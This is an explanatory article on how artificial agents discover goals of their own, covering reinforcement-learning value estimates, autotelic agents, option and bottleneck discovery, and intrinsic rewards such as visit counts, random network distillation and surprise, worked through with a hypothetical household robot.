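# Goal discovery in artificial agents: how an agent finds new goals in anomalies and opportunities

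## What it means for an agent to discover a goal

A goal is a condition that an agent tries to bring about, together with a test of whether the condition holds. An agent discovers a goal when it adds one that nobody specified for it to its set of possible goals. Most artificial agents never do this. A designer decides what counts as success, usually by assigning it a numerical reward, and the agent learns only how to increase that reward. Researchers who study people have often done something similar. Molinaro and Collins point out in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023) that computational theories of learning often take goals as given, and that most experimenters give participants an objective and ignore the goals they already had.

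Work on the subject comes mainly from developmental robotics, which uses robots to model how children learn, and reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes the convergence of the two fields.

A hypothetical household robot earns reward only for delivering parcels from the hall to various rooms. One of the rooms, the study, is locked, and its key is in a kitchen drawer. A lever on the hall wall turns on a lamp. There is also a cat, and the robot's actions don't affect where it goes. One day the robot backs into the lever and the lamp comes on, but the robot earns no reward. What would make it treat the lit lamp as a goal from then on?

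### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a discount factor. A state is a full description of the house at one moment, including where the robot is, what it is carrying, whether the lamp is on and where the cat is. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

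A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each available action. The external reward is the numerical signal that a designer or environment supplies to define the task. Here it is 1 on the step when the robot puts a parcel down in the right room, and 0 on every other step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is then the discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards:

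V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

If γ = 0.9 and the robot will put down a single parcel on its third step from now, the value of its present state is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. One step later, the value is 0.9.

The robot does not start out knowing these values. It keeps estimates and corrects them as it goes, using the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. Suppose that, early in training, the robot estimates the value of the hall at 0.5 and the corridor beyond it at 0.8. It steps into the corridor and receives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the hall was better than the robot had estimated. If it corrects by half the error, its new estimate for the hall is 0.61.

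The robot can make this correction long before it delivers anything. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives an everyday example. A driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, but ten minutes later is stuck behind a truck and expects to need another ten. The driver can already learn that the first estimate was at least five minutes short, before getting home and finding that it was eight minutes short.

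Suppose the robot has learned its job and its estimates are accurate. It stands in the hall, three steps from a delivery, and pulls the lever. The lamp lights, the reward is 0, and the delivery is still three steps away, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. By the only standard the robot has, lighting the lamp was a small mistake, and further training on parcels will not change that. Something outside this calculation has to turn the lit lamp into a goal.

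### Policies that take a goal as input

An agent can pursue many goals with one goal-conditioned policy, a learned rule that chooses actions based on the state and the current goal. Each goal g has its own reward. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 when the state equals g and 0 otherwise. Values and temporal-difference errors work as before, except that each state has a separate value for each goal.

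If g is "lamp lit" and the robot's estimate for reaching it is still 0, the first pull of the lever produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The middle term is 0 because the attempt ends when the lamp lights, so there is no later value to add. Under the parcel reward, the same pull produced an error of −0.081.

Requiring the whole state to equal g is too strict for most purposes, because the cat would have to sit exactly where it sat the first time the lamp came on. Colas and colleagues therefore define a goal as a compact description, usually a vector of numbers, paired with an achievement function that measures the agent's progress towards the goal. The function can depend only on the lamp's brightness, so the cat's position doesn't matter. It can also express looser goals, such as finding an object that is either red or wooden.

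In the standard set-up with many goals, as Colas and colleagues describe it, engineers fix the set of goals beforehand and supply the reward function for each, so the agent doesn't discover any goals itself. A robot could master "key in gripper" and "study door open" without lighting the lamp ever becoming one of its goals.

An option is a temporally extended action. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define it by three components: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. A robot's "fetch the key" option might start anywhere in the house, steer the robot to the kitchen drawer and stop once the gripper has closed on the key. The robot can choose this option as it would choose a single movement. Many options also have their own reward, such as 1 for holding the key, which makes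 them look very much like goals.

### Discovery, inference, selection and subgoals

Four processes are easy to run together here. In the house they come apart:

- Goal discovery: after the accident with the lever, the robot adds "lamp lit" to the conditions it may pursue. Nobody had put it there.
- Goal inference: the residents want parcels with red labels taken upstairs but have not told the robot, which works this out from the deliveries that earn reward. The goal already existed.
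- Goal selection: the robot could now pursue "lamp lit", "key in gripper" or "study door open", and for the next hour it picks the door.
- Subgoal finding: a parcel is addressed to the study, so the robot goes to get the key.

We can tell a subgoal from a discovered goal by asking whether the robot would still have a reason to pursue it if there were no parcels to deliver. If the robot fetched the key only to make a delivery, it would have no reason to fetch the key without parcels. Molinaro and Collins describe subgoals this way, as states that acquire value because reaching them predicts success at the overall goal. Whether a state is a subgoal depends on why the robot pursues it, so the lit lamp would also be a subgoal if the robot needed the light to read labels.

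An algorithm may find a subgoal that no engineer specified. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods that identify keys and doorways as bottlenecks, which are states an agent must pass through to reach more of its environment. One early method looks for states that appear in successful runs but not in failed ones. This is a kind of discovery, but someone had to define success before the search could start.

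Goal inference can look even more like discovery in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated objective. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the games test, and describes it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without being told. But every level ends at a win condition that a developer wrote, and a player who decided that some other arrangement of cells was worth making would get no credit for it.

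So the games test goal inference, and AI systems have become much better at it. In March 2026 the foundation reported that frontier systems scored below 1%, while human testers could solve every environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had reached 62.7% by September. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test set-up. We can't tell from these scores whether either model would come up with a goal of its own.

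Molinaro and Collins suggest treating goal selection as an ordinary choice between options of different value, which researchers already know how to study. That seems reasonable once there are candidate goals to choose between, but it doesn't explain how the lit lamp became a candidate.

The phrase "nobody specified" in the definition of goal discovery is hard to apply. Suppose the designer wrote a rule that whenever something in the house changes abruptly after the robot moves, the robot stores the change as a goal. If the robot then stores the lit lamp as a goal, the designer has in a way specified it, since the rule and the house together determine the result. But the designer need not have known that there was a lamp, and the same rule would produce different goals in another house. That seems enough to count as discovery, though it makes discovery a matter of degree. A robot whose designer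 has already given it a variable for "lamp on or off" has less left to discover than one that starts from camera images and has to work out that lamps exist.

Newness is also a matter of degree. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines it relative to an observer. An agent could keep setting itself slightly higher target speeds forever, getting ever closer to its top speed. A lenient observer would have to accept each speed as a new goal, while a stricter one would say that the agent had found a single goal and kept raising the target speed.

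### Autotelic agents

An autotelic agent represents, generates, selects and pursues its own goals. Colas and colleagues proposed the term, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). They write that, besides how to act, such an agent may have to learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible, which to try next, and how to tell when it has met one.

In practice, Colas and colleagues apply the word "autotelic" broadly. Any agent that selects its own goals qualifies, even if engineers supplied everything else on the list. One example is Agent57, an existing reinforcement-learning system. At the start of each training episode, Agent57 picks how heavily to weigh the external reward against an intrinsic reward, a signal that an agent computes from its own experience. Its developers did not talk about goals, but Colas and colleagues suggest regarding the weighting as a goal and the mechanism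 that picks it as part of the agent. Agent57 then counts as autotelic, although its behaviour is the same.

That definition is reasonable, but it makes the label weak evidence of goal discovery, since a robot that chose every morning among three factory-installed goals would qualify for it. Sigaud and colleagues reserve the word for agents whose goal generation is entirely internal, and they note that even an autonomous agent may keep sampling from the same limited set. They also distinguish teachable agents, whose choice of goals people can influence. A resident who tells the robot to light the lamp has specified the goal. It is less clear whether anyone has specified it when the resident only demonstrates the lever and the robot forms a goal from what it saw.

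### From candidate to retired goal

The robot must complete five stages to make the lit lamp a goal of its own and keep that goal from dominating its later behavior.

1. Detect or imagine a candidate. The lamp comes on and the robot registers that something unusual has happened. Alternatively, it comes up with a condition that it has never observed, such as the lamp lit and the study door open at once. An agent that can only detect will never aim at anything that has not already happened to it.

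2. Represent the candidate, with a test of success. It is easy to get the test wrong. "The hall is bright" also holds at noon, and a robot with that test may learn to wait for the sun. A test need not concern a single moment, either. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, allow a goal to be any function that scores a whole stretch of behaviour, so crossing the hall without coming within a metre of the cat would do.

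3. Judge its worth. "The cat is on the stairs" is a condition that the robot can describe and test perfectly well, and can do nothing about. Forestier and colleagues give moving an uncontrollable object as their example of an unreachable goal. However long the agent practises, it gets no better, and an agent that favours goals on which it is improving will turn to something else. It cannot know at the outset which goals are reachable, so some wasted effort on the cat is probably unavoidable. Goals can also be too easy. Gershman asks what would stop an agent that chooses its own rewards from making every state infinitely rewarding.

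4. Pursue it. The goal goes into the policy as an input, and the robot learns from the reward that its own test generates. Researchers have built something close to this. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) describes GRAIL, a robotic system that stores interesting events as goals and trains a separate skill for each. In the version that *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019) describes, the goal was to light up a target sphere, and the system learned by temporal-difference methods from a reward that it generated for doing so.

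5. Retire it. An agent that chose its goals purely by their value, Gershman observes, would keep choosing the nearest achievable one. The robot would stand at the lever all day. Something has to remove the attraction of a goal once the robot has mastered it, and Gershman's candidate is to value goals by the pleasant surprises they still promise. Retiring a goal need not mean forgetting the skill. Somebody may yet ask for the lamp.

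Working systems repeat these stages, not always in this order. Colas and colleagues describe a general algorithm in which the agent picks a goal, acts, stores what happened and then rescores the stored experience, sometimes against goals it was not pursuing at the time. If the robot reaches for the key and its elbow lands on the lever, it still learns something about lighting the lamp.

### Why not write a better reward?

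A designer who wants the lamps lit could reward the robot for lighting them, but only if the designer thinks of lamps. Other houses might have things the designer didn't think of, such as a skylight with a crank or a dumbwaiter. Sigaud and colleagues make the general point that designers cannot supply reward functions in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate.

It looks hopeless for designers to list the worthwhile conditions one by one for a house that nobody has surveyed, but this doesn't prove that no fixed reward could work. Gershman treats the choice of goals as a decision problem on top of the ordinary one, but grants that the two together can be rewritten as a single Markov decision process with a larger set of states. A designer could also fix one very general reward, such as a reward for encountering anything new, and hope that it leads the agent to light lamps.

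Discovery may help even when the designer knows exactly what the robot should learn. Forestier and colleagues ran experiments in a simulated two-dimensional world, in Minecraft and on a humanoid robot. In one comparison, agents that explored many objects learned to control a target object far more efficiently than agents that explored only that object. The researchers argue that for a hard skill such as tool use, rewards are too rare or too misleading for an agent to learn it by aiming at it from the start, and that easier goals provide stepping stones. A robot that has already played with the key for its own sake is better prepared when the first parcel for the study arrives.

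The result is more direct evidence for self-chosen goals than for discovered ones. The experimenters had defined the goal spaces, one for each object and each kind of signal (position, sound or light), so the agents only chose what to practise within those spaces.

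## How goal discovery differs from discovering abstractions

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long built agents that discover things for themselves, mostly abstractions. An abstraction is a compressed description of states, or an extended action, that makes a given task easier to learn or plan. A robot that tracks which room it is in but not which floor tile it is on has compressed its states. If it can also choose "go to the living-room door" as a single action, that extended action is called an option. Hierarchical reinforcement learning studies agents that choose among both options and single movements.

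*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets three requirements for a good abstraction. It should let the agent represent near-optimal behaviour, be efficient for the agent to build, and reduce planning or learning time. These requirements assume that the reward is already given, because behaviour can only be near-optimal relative to a reward.

Options can't raise the highest reward an agent could get, because a policy that chooses single movements can already represent the best behaviour, but they can lower it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves an agent from learning the motor control but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Finding good options can also take more experience and computation than solving the task without them, so it makes most sense for an agent that will face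 many tasks in the same environment.

### Finding a door by cutting a graph

Many methods look for bottlenecks such as doorways. One of them, Q-Cut, finds bottlenecks by cutting a graph. Suppose the hall is three floor tiles wide, and a doorway one tile wide leads from it to the living room. Following the description by Klissarov and colleagues, the robot would go through these steps:

1. It wanders around and records its transitions.
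2. It builds a graph with a node for every state, and an edge from one state to another wherever a single action can take it there.
3. It takes a start state in the hall and a goal state in the living room, and looks for the cheapest way to divide the graph so that they end up on different sides. The cost of a division is the total probability of the transitions that cross it. A cut across the hall costs 3, because the robot can cross at three tiles. A cut at the doorway costs 1. There are exponentially many possible divisions, but standard algorithms find the cheapest without trying them all.
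4. It treats the states just beyond the cheapest cut as bottlenecks. Here that is the doorway.
5. It gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching the doorway and trains a policy on that reward. The resulting option can start anywhere and stops at the doorway.
6. It learns when to choose the option, this time using the reward for parcels.

Q-Cut needs a graph of the whole house, and building such a graph becomes impractical in large environments. A later method, L-Cut, builds a small graph from the states the agent visits in a single episode. Other methods score each state by how often it lies on the shortest paths between other states.

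Suppose the robot is in the hall with a parcel, six steps from the doorway, and will put the parcel down on the sixth step after the doorway. With a discount factor of 0.9, the doorway has a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and the robot's position has a value of 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. A planner starts with every value at 0 and updates all the states once per sweep. With single movements, the value of the delivery moves back one step per sweep, so the planner needs twelve sweeps to reach the robot's position. With the option, it can calculate the value of the robot's position from the doorway's value in one update, 0.9⁶ × 0.59 ≈ 0.31, and it finishes on the seventh sweep.

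The planner gets the same answer sooner. Delivering a parcel still earns 1, and lighting the lamp still earns nothing.

### Two levels and two rewards

Gershman describes the choice of goals with two Markov decision processes, one on top of the other. A state of the upper process is a pair m = (g, ω), where g is the current goal and ω represents the facts about the agent that are relevant to choosing a goal. For the robot, ω might include how reliably it can light the lamp. An upper-level policy, π̃(g | m), chooses the next goal. That choice defines the reward of the lower process, in which the robot moves around the house and tries to reach g.

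The upper process has its own value function, which Gershman calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's state. Two robots in identical houses could therefore rank the same goals differently.

Gershman argues that adopting a new goal is fundamentally different from choosing an option. An agent that chooses an option follows a lower-level policy for a while, but its reward function stays the same whichever option it chooses. Picking a patch of trees to forage in is like choosing an option, whereas deciding to have a baby changes what a person finds rewarding.

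This is hard to reconcile with how researchers train options, since many options have their own reward. Klissarov and colleagues call it an "option reward" and distinguish it from the environment's reward. They also describe feudal reinforcement learning, an older scheme in which "managers" choose the reward for "workers" by setting subgoals and rewarding the workers for achieving them.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent trains an option at one stage and decides whether to use it at another. While the robot is training its door option, it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the doorway. When it later considers using the option, it adds the parcel reward it expects along the way to the value of the place where the option stops, and no longer counts the 1 for the doorway. So Gershman's claim holds for how an agent chooses among options, but not for how it learns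 them.

So neither a second, internal reward nor the way the agent found the state is enough to show that it has discovered a goal. If we leave out the cat and the parcels, a state consists only of the robot's position and whether the lamp is on. The graph then contains the floor plan twice, once with the lamp on and once with it off, and the only way from one copy to the other is to use the lever. A method that looks for thin connections could easily cut the graph there. The robot would then have an option for lighting the lamp, and would train it with a reward of 1 for the lit lamp, just as it would if "lamp lit" were a goal. But a planner whose only goal was to deliver parcels would have no use for the option, since lighting the lamp doesn't bring any delivery closer.

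### What the internal reward is for

It is better to ask what the internal reward is for, which we can usually learn by considering what would make the agent or its designer give it up.

The reward for reaching the doorway is meant to help with deliveries, and the option would not be worth keeping if it never did. But this reward is only loosely related to deliveries, because most bottleneck methods are based on how states connect and don't take into account where the rewards are. Leaving out the rewards is useful because the same doorway serves any task in the room beyond, but it can also go wrong.

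Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid world with two rooms and a hallway state between them. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in the second room, but lost 1 for every step in a region between the start and the hallway. Planning with an option that took the shortest path to the hallway, straight through that region, was slower than planning with no options. An option that reached the same hallway state by going around the region made planning much faster.

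The better option came from what they call a reward-respecting subtask. The agent keeps collecting the original reward while the option runs, and gets a bonus if it stops where some feature of the state is high. Suppose the robot estimates the value of a state by adding up weighted features, v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …, and feature i is "key in gripper". The value of stopping in state s is then

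zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

where wᵢ is the feature's current weight and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it takes over time. On a day with no parcels for the study, the key might have a weight of 0, and standing at the drawer with the key might have a value of 0.2. If the key's weight has been as high as 0.5 on other days, stopping there counts as 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. So the robot learns how to fetch the key before it needs to, while still avoiding routes with heavy penalties.

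Sutton and colleagues abbreviate the procedure as STOMP: set a subtask, learn an option that solves it, learn a model of what the option does, and plan with the model. In the two-room world, the results depended on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent took the route around the penalties. With a weight of 100, the bonus outweighed the penalties, and the agent went back to taking the shortest path. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but fell behind later.

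This method ties the internal reward closely to the external one. Sutton and colleagues count an option as useful if it is the best choice in at least one state during planning. They also see little point in creating a subtask for a feature unless its weight is sometimes high and sometimes low. For a robot that only delivers parcels, the weight of "lamp lit" would stay at 0, so the robot would have no reason to create a subtask for it.

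An agent can also create a subgoal because a place is unfamiliar. *Successor Options* (Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran, 2019) presents an algorithm for environments where random wandering doesn't get the agent far enough. For each state, the algorithm estimates how often the agent will visit every other state afterwards, and it treats a low total as a sign that the agent has rarely visited that state. It groups states with fairly low totals, picks a representative of each group as a subgoal, and trains an option for reaching it. The agent uses these options to explore further, and then the algorithm replaces them with new ones.

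If the robot had been on the upstairs landing only a few times, the landing could become a subgoal of this kind. This is a harder case than the key because the algorithm doesn't use the external reward, so the robot would head for the landing even if there were no parcels. But it would go there only to get to know the house, which its designers want so that it can do later tasks. Once it knew the landing well, it would no longer have that reason to go. The landing therefore seems to be rightly described as a "subgoal of exploration".

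Now suppose the robot knows the whole house, there are no parcels, and it still sometimes sets out to light the lamp. Nothing we could tell it about deliveries would make it stop. Gershman gives human examples of this kind of goal, such as that of the man who holds the record for the most pubs visited, at 46,495. Gershman also describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could easily reach some pencils on a wall but had to jump for others. Most children took an easy one when adults told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when adults invited them to play.

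People pursue such goals efficiently once they have chosen them, and the robot could too. On the way back to the lever, it could use the option for reaching the living-room door that it learned for deliveries, even though its goal now has nothing to do with deliveries.

### Is the upper level just another fixed objective?

One objection to the two-level picture is that we can always remove the second level. To do this, we put the current goal and the relevant facts about the agent into the state, add "choose a goal" to the list of actions, and write a single reward function for the result. Gershman accepts that this always works. Researchers already do something similar when they treat hunger, which seems internal to an animal, as part of its environment.

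Gershman replies that two levels make the computation easier. Suppose the house has 10,000 states, and the robot has 50 possible goals and 20 levels of skill. The combined process has 10 million states. If the robot first settles on a goal and treats its skill level as fixed, it can work out how to act using only 10,000 states. It may then persist with a bad goal, as people often do, although Gershman suggests that persistence can help when many goals compete for attention.

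That is a good reason for an engineer to use two levels, but it doesn't show that goal discovery is more than a convenient description. A stronger reply is that we can still ask whether the robot in the combined version lights the lamp because it expects this to help with parcels, and the answer is the same as before. The objection does show that we shouldn't define goal discovery by counting levels.

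The other objection is that a designer who writes a rule for choosing goals still gives the agent a fixed objective, only a more abstract one. If the robot picks goals that it expects to lead to pleasant surprises, its real objective is pleasant surprises, and the lamp is only a means to them.

I think most of this has to be conceded.

 

Someone wrote the robot's rule to seek pleasant surprises, and that rule stays fixed. But like the earlier rule for storing abrupt changes, it would produce different goals in a different house. Gershman makes a related point that even if natural selection produced every form of biological intelligence, knowing this does little to explain how intelligence works. Similarly, describing a robot that keeps lighting a lamp as seeking pleasant surprises leaves out most of what we would want to know about it.

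In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out a problem with where an agent gets its rule for choosing goals. If its goals determine what it values, it can't use those values to choose its goals without circular reasoning. If it uses a higher preference instead, we can ask what justifies that preference, and so on forever.

One proposal is to stop the regress with a property that is desirable whatever the goal is. An agent should be able to reach every outcome that its goal distinguishes through a series of limited changes to its behaviour. The size of each change is measured by comparing the experiences that the old and new policies produce, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Checkmate fails this test in the opening of a chess game because a player can't plan that far ahead.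 The player can instead work towards developing the pieces and controlling the centre.

The algorithm takes the agent's current goal as an input and, when an outcome is out of reach, inserts an easier one on the way to it. This is a sensible way to improve a goal, but it doesn't explain where the first goal comes from. For example, a robot with no interest in lamps would not become interested in them this way.

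### How goals and abstractions depend on each other

Goal discovery and abstraction discovery differ, but each makes little progress without the other. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions that the goal ranks equally belong to the same "telic state", so the goal determines which differences the agent can ignore.

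Their example is a walk to the park with six possible routes. If you only want to reach the park, the six routes are equivalent and form one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the town is the same, but the routes split into two telic states, one for routes that pass the café and one for routes that don't.

For a robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels, two trips that differ only in whether the lamp was on are equivalent. When the robot discovers "lamp lit" as a new goal, it also has to change its abstraction to distinguish those trips. Amir and colleagues predict that agents built on this principle would learn faster when rewards are rare and depend on a long sequence of events, but this is still unconfirmed.

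Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, start from rewards and derive goals from them. They consider an agent that sees a context c, takes an action a and receives a reward, which they write as

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here h(c) is the goal that the context calls for, and f(a) is the outcome of the action. Both are points in the same small space, and the reward falls as the squared distance between them grows. If the context is the label on a parcel, h(c) could be the spot where the parcel belongs and f(a) the spot where the robot leaves it. If those spots were two metres apart, the first term would be −4. The last two terms are the parts of the reward that depend only on the context or only on the action.

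Going from goals to rewards in this way is easy, and Rolf and Asada show how to get from rewards back to goals. Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, first fits the reward with a table of coefficients for pairs of features. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, to find the few combinations of context and action features that matter most to the reward. These become the axes of the small space. Finally, it positions the goals and outcomes to minimize the two leftover terms. With suitable features, the method can approximate any continuous reward function as closely as one likes.

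In a test on 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, the method had to choose which of 49 news items to feature for each visitor. With five dimensions, it got an estimated 2.25 times as many clicks as random choice, while a standard method needed eight dimensions to reach 2.15 times. But favouring the most popular items, without using any goals, gave 2.06 times as many, so the learned goals added only a little.

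A second experiment comes closer to goal discovery. A simulated arm with three joints earned reward according to how much was visible in one region of an image, and it earned the most when its hand and an object were close together. The learned goals came to represent the object's position, and the learned outcomes the hand's position. The arm learned to touch the object consistently, although nobody had told it to reach for anything. The researchers had made this easier by including both positions in the context and fixing the number of dimensions at two.

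This method derives the goal and the abstraction from the same calculation, and both depend on the reward. A reward for interesting views led to reaching, while a reward for parcels would lead to places for parcels and make the lamp irrelevant. Since we can redescribe practically any reward in terms of goals, and in infinitely many ways, finding such a description that fits an agent doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own.

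This creates a problem for a robot that compresses its states to suit its current task. Leaving the lamp out of its description of the house would meet all three of Abel's requirements, since the robot could still deliver parcels as well as before and would have less to learn and plan with. But it could no longer make "lamp lit" a goal, because it couldn't test whether the lamp was lit. It wouldn't even detect that anything had happened when it backed into the lever. To discover goals that its designer didn't think of, the robot has to keep track of some things that don't affect its reward.

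## Noticing that something is unusual

Suppose the robot does keep track of the lamp. When it backs into the lever and the hall lights up, it still needs some way of registering that this was out of the ordinary. Learning agents usually do this with an intrinsic reward, which they add to the external one:

r = r_external + β × r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how strongly the intrinsic reward influences behaviour. This reward can be computed in many ways, and which events count as unusual depends on the method.

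### Counting visits

The simplest signal is a count, N(s), of the agent's visits to each state s. The agent gives itself a bonus of 1/√N(s), which is 1 for a state with one visit, 0.5 for a state with four and 0.1 for a state with 100. The formula uses a square root because the error in an average of N observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this bonus balances exploring against collecting reward almost optimally, even when actions have highly random results.

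Counting how often the robot has seen each state works poorly when a state describes the whole house. The robot may have passed the lit lamp fifty times, but never with the cat on the stair where it is now, so almost every count is 1 and everything looks new. Camera images make this worse, since two pictures of the same hall nearly always differ in some pixel.

A pseudocount is an estimate that behaves like a visit count but lets similar observations share their visits. Researchers first derived pseudocounts, in 2016 and 2017, from models that estimate how probable each image is. Those models had to meet awkward conditions, such as updating exactly once per visit, which rules out the usual practice of training on batches. The Coin Flip Network, which Lobel and colleagues introduced, avoids these conditions:

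1. Each time the robot sees an image, it flips d coins, writes +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and stores the list with the image.
2. It trains a neural network to predict the list from the image. The network can't succeed, because the coins are random. If the same image has come up n times with n different lists, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average of those lists.
3. The robot squares each number in the network's output, adds the squares and divides by d. The expected result is 1/n, because averages of coin flips close in on zero as the flips accumulate.
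4. It takes the square root, which gives the bonus.

Suppose the robot has seen the lit hall three times and flipped four coins each time, getting (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1, 1). The average is (⅓, −⅓, −1, ⅓). The squares add up to 4/3, and dividing by 4 gives ⅓, so the estimated count is 3 and the bonus is about 0.58. The estimate happens to be exact here, but it is usually somewhat off, and flipping more coins makes it more accurate.

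The network tends to output numbers near zero for an image unlike anything in the training data, which would make it look like the most familiar sight in the house. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, untrained network, scaled so that a new image starts with a count of about 1.

The method recovered the bonus accurately in a test on images of a 42-by-42 grid, where its estimates could be compared with the true counts. PixelCNN, an older probability model, gave the same bonus to states that the agent had visited once and states it had visited 25 times. The method has since been used outside robotics and games. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses it to estimate how often a prompt and response have already come up while a language model learns from human preferences.

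### Imitating a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two neural networks to measure novelty without counting. The target network, whose random weights never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. The list is arbitrary, but the same image always produces the same list. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output for images the agent has seen, and the bonus is its squared error. After thousands of trips through the dark hall, the predictor matches the target closely there. When the lamp comes on, the predictor has not been trained on such an image, so its error jumps.

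A good enough predictor might learn to copy the target on every input, and then nothing would look new. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured the error on unseen examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as a measure of novelty should. Still, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) calls it a serious drawback that the signal disappears over time as the predictor generalizes.

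The method became popular because of its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many linked rooms and rare rewards. Agents trained without external reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. Those trained with both external reward and the bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

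However, the size of the bonus is hard to interpret. In the grid test by Lobel and colleagues, the bonus varied a lot between states with the same visit count N, and for frequently visited states it fell faster than 1/√N. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which also lets researchers analyse how the bonus shrinks.

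### Predicting what happens next

Other signals depend on a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current state and action. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the prediction and what the agent observes. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this idea in 1991. If the robot predicts that the hall's brightness will stay at 0.1 and the lever raises it to 0.9, the error is 0.8. Unlike the temporal-difference error, this error does not depend on parcels. After enough pulls, the robot predicts 0.9 and the intrinsic reward drops to 0.

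An agent can also train several world models on the same experience, starting each from different random weights, and reward itself where they disagree. Suppose five models predict that pulling the lever will produce a brightness of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.08. Once the robot has pulled the lever often, all five predict 0.9 and the variance is 0. Unlike prediction error, disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, so the robot can compute it before touching the lever. This makes disagreement useful for choosing what to try, but the robot can't use it to detect that a particular result was odd.

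### Novelty and surprise

An observation is novel if the agent has rarely seen it, and surprising if it contradicts what the agent predicted. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, give each a formula:

novelty = −ln p(s′)

surprise = −ln P(s′ | s, a)

Here p(s′) is the fraction of the agent's observations so far in which it was in state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is its estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Both estimates include one imaginary initial observation, split evenly among all the states.

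The first time the lamp comes on, it is both novel and surprising. But suppose the robot divides the house into 100 states and has made 10,000 observations. It has pulled the lever 99 times, and the lamp has lit every time. On the next pull, the bulb has blown and the hall stays dark. The dark hall's novelty is only −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6, because the robot has seen it 2,000 times, but its surprise is −ln 0.0001 ≈ 9.2.

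The upstairs landing is the opposite case. The robot has been there four times, each time by climbing the last stair, and climbing that stair has never led anywhere else. When the robot climbs it again, the novelty of the landing is about 7.8 and the surprise is about 0.2.

Visit counts, pseudocounts and random network distillation would all miss the blown bulb, as long as the dark hall looks the same as before. An agent that measured only surprise would mostly ignore the landing. Some planning agents look for anomalies like the bulb by checking whether their actions had the expected effects.

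### The noise trap

If the living room has a television tuned to static, a robot that rewards itself for prediction error will stay in front of it. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) simulates such a screen with 200 pixels, each randomly 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the error for the whole screen is √(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07. This error is as large on the millionth frame as on the first, so the robot's reward does not shrink as it watches.

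Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It arises when an agent confuses epistemic uncertainty, which more experience would remove, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and would remain. The lever produces a large error at first because the robot hasn't learned about it yet, but the static keeps producing large errors because it is random.

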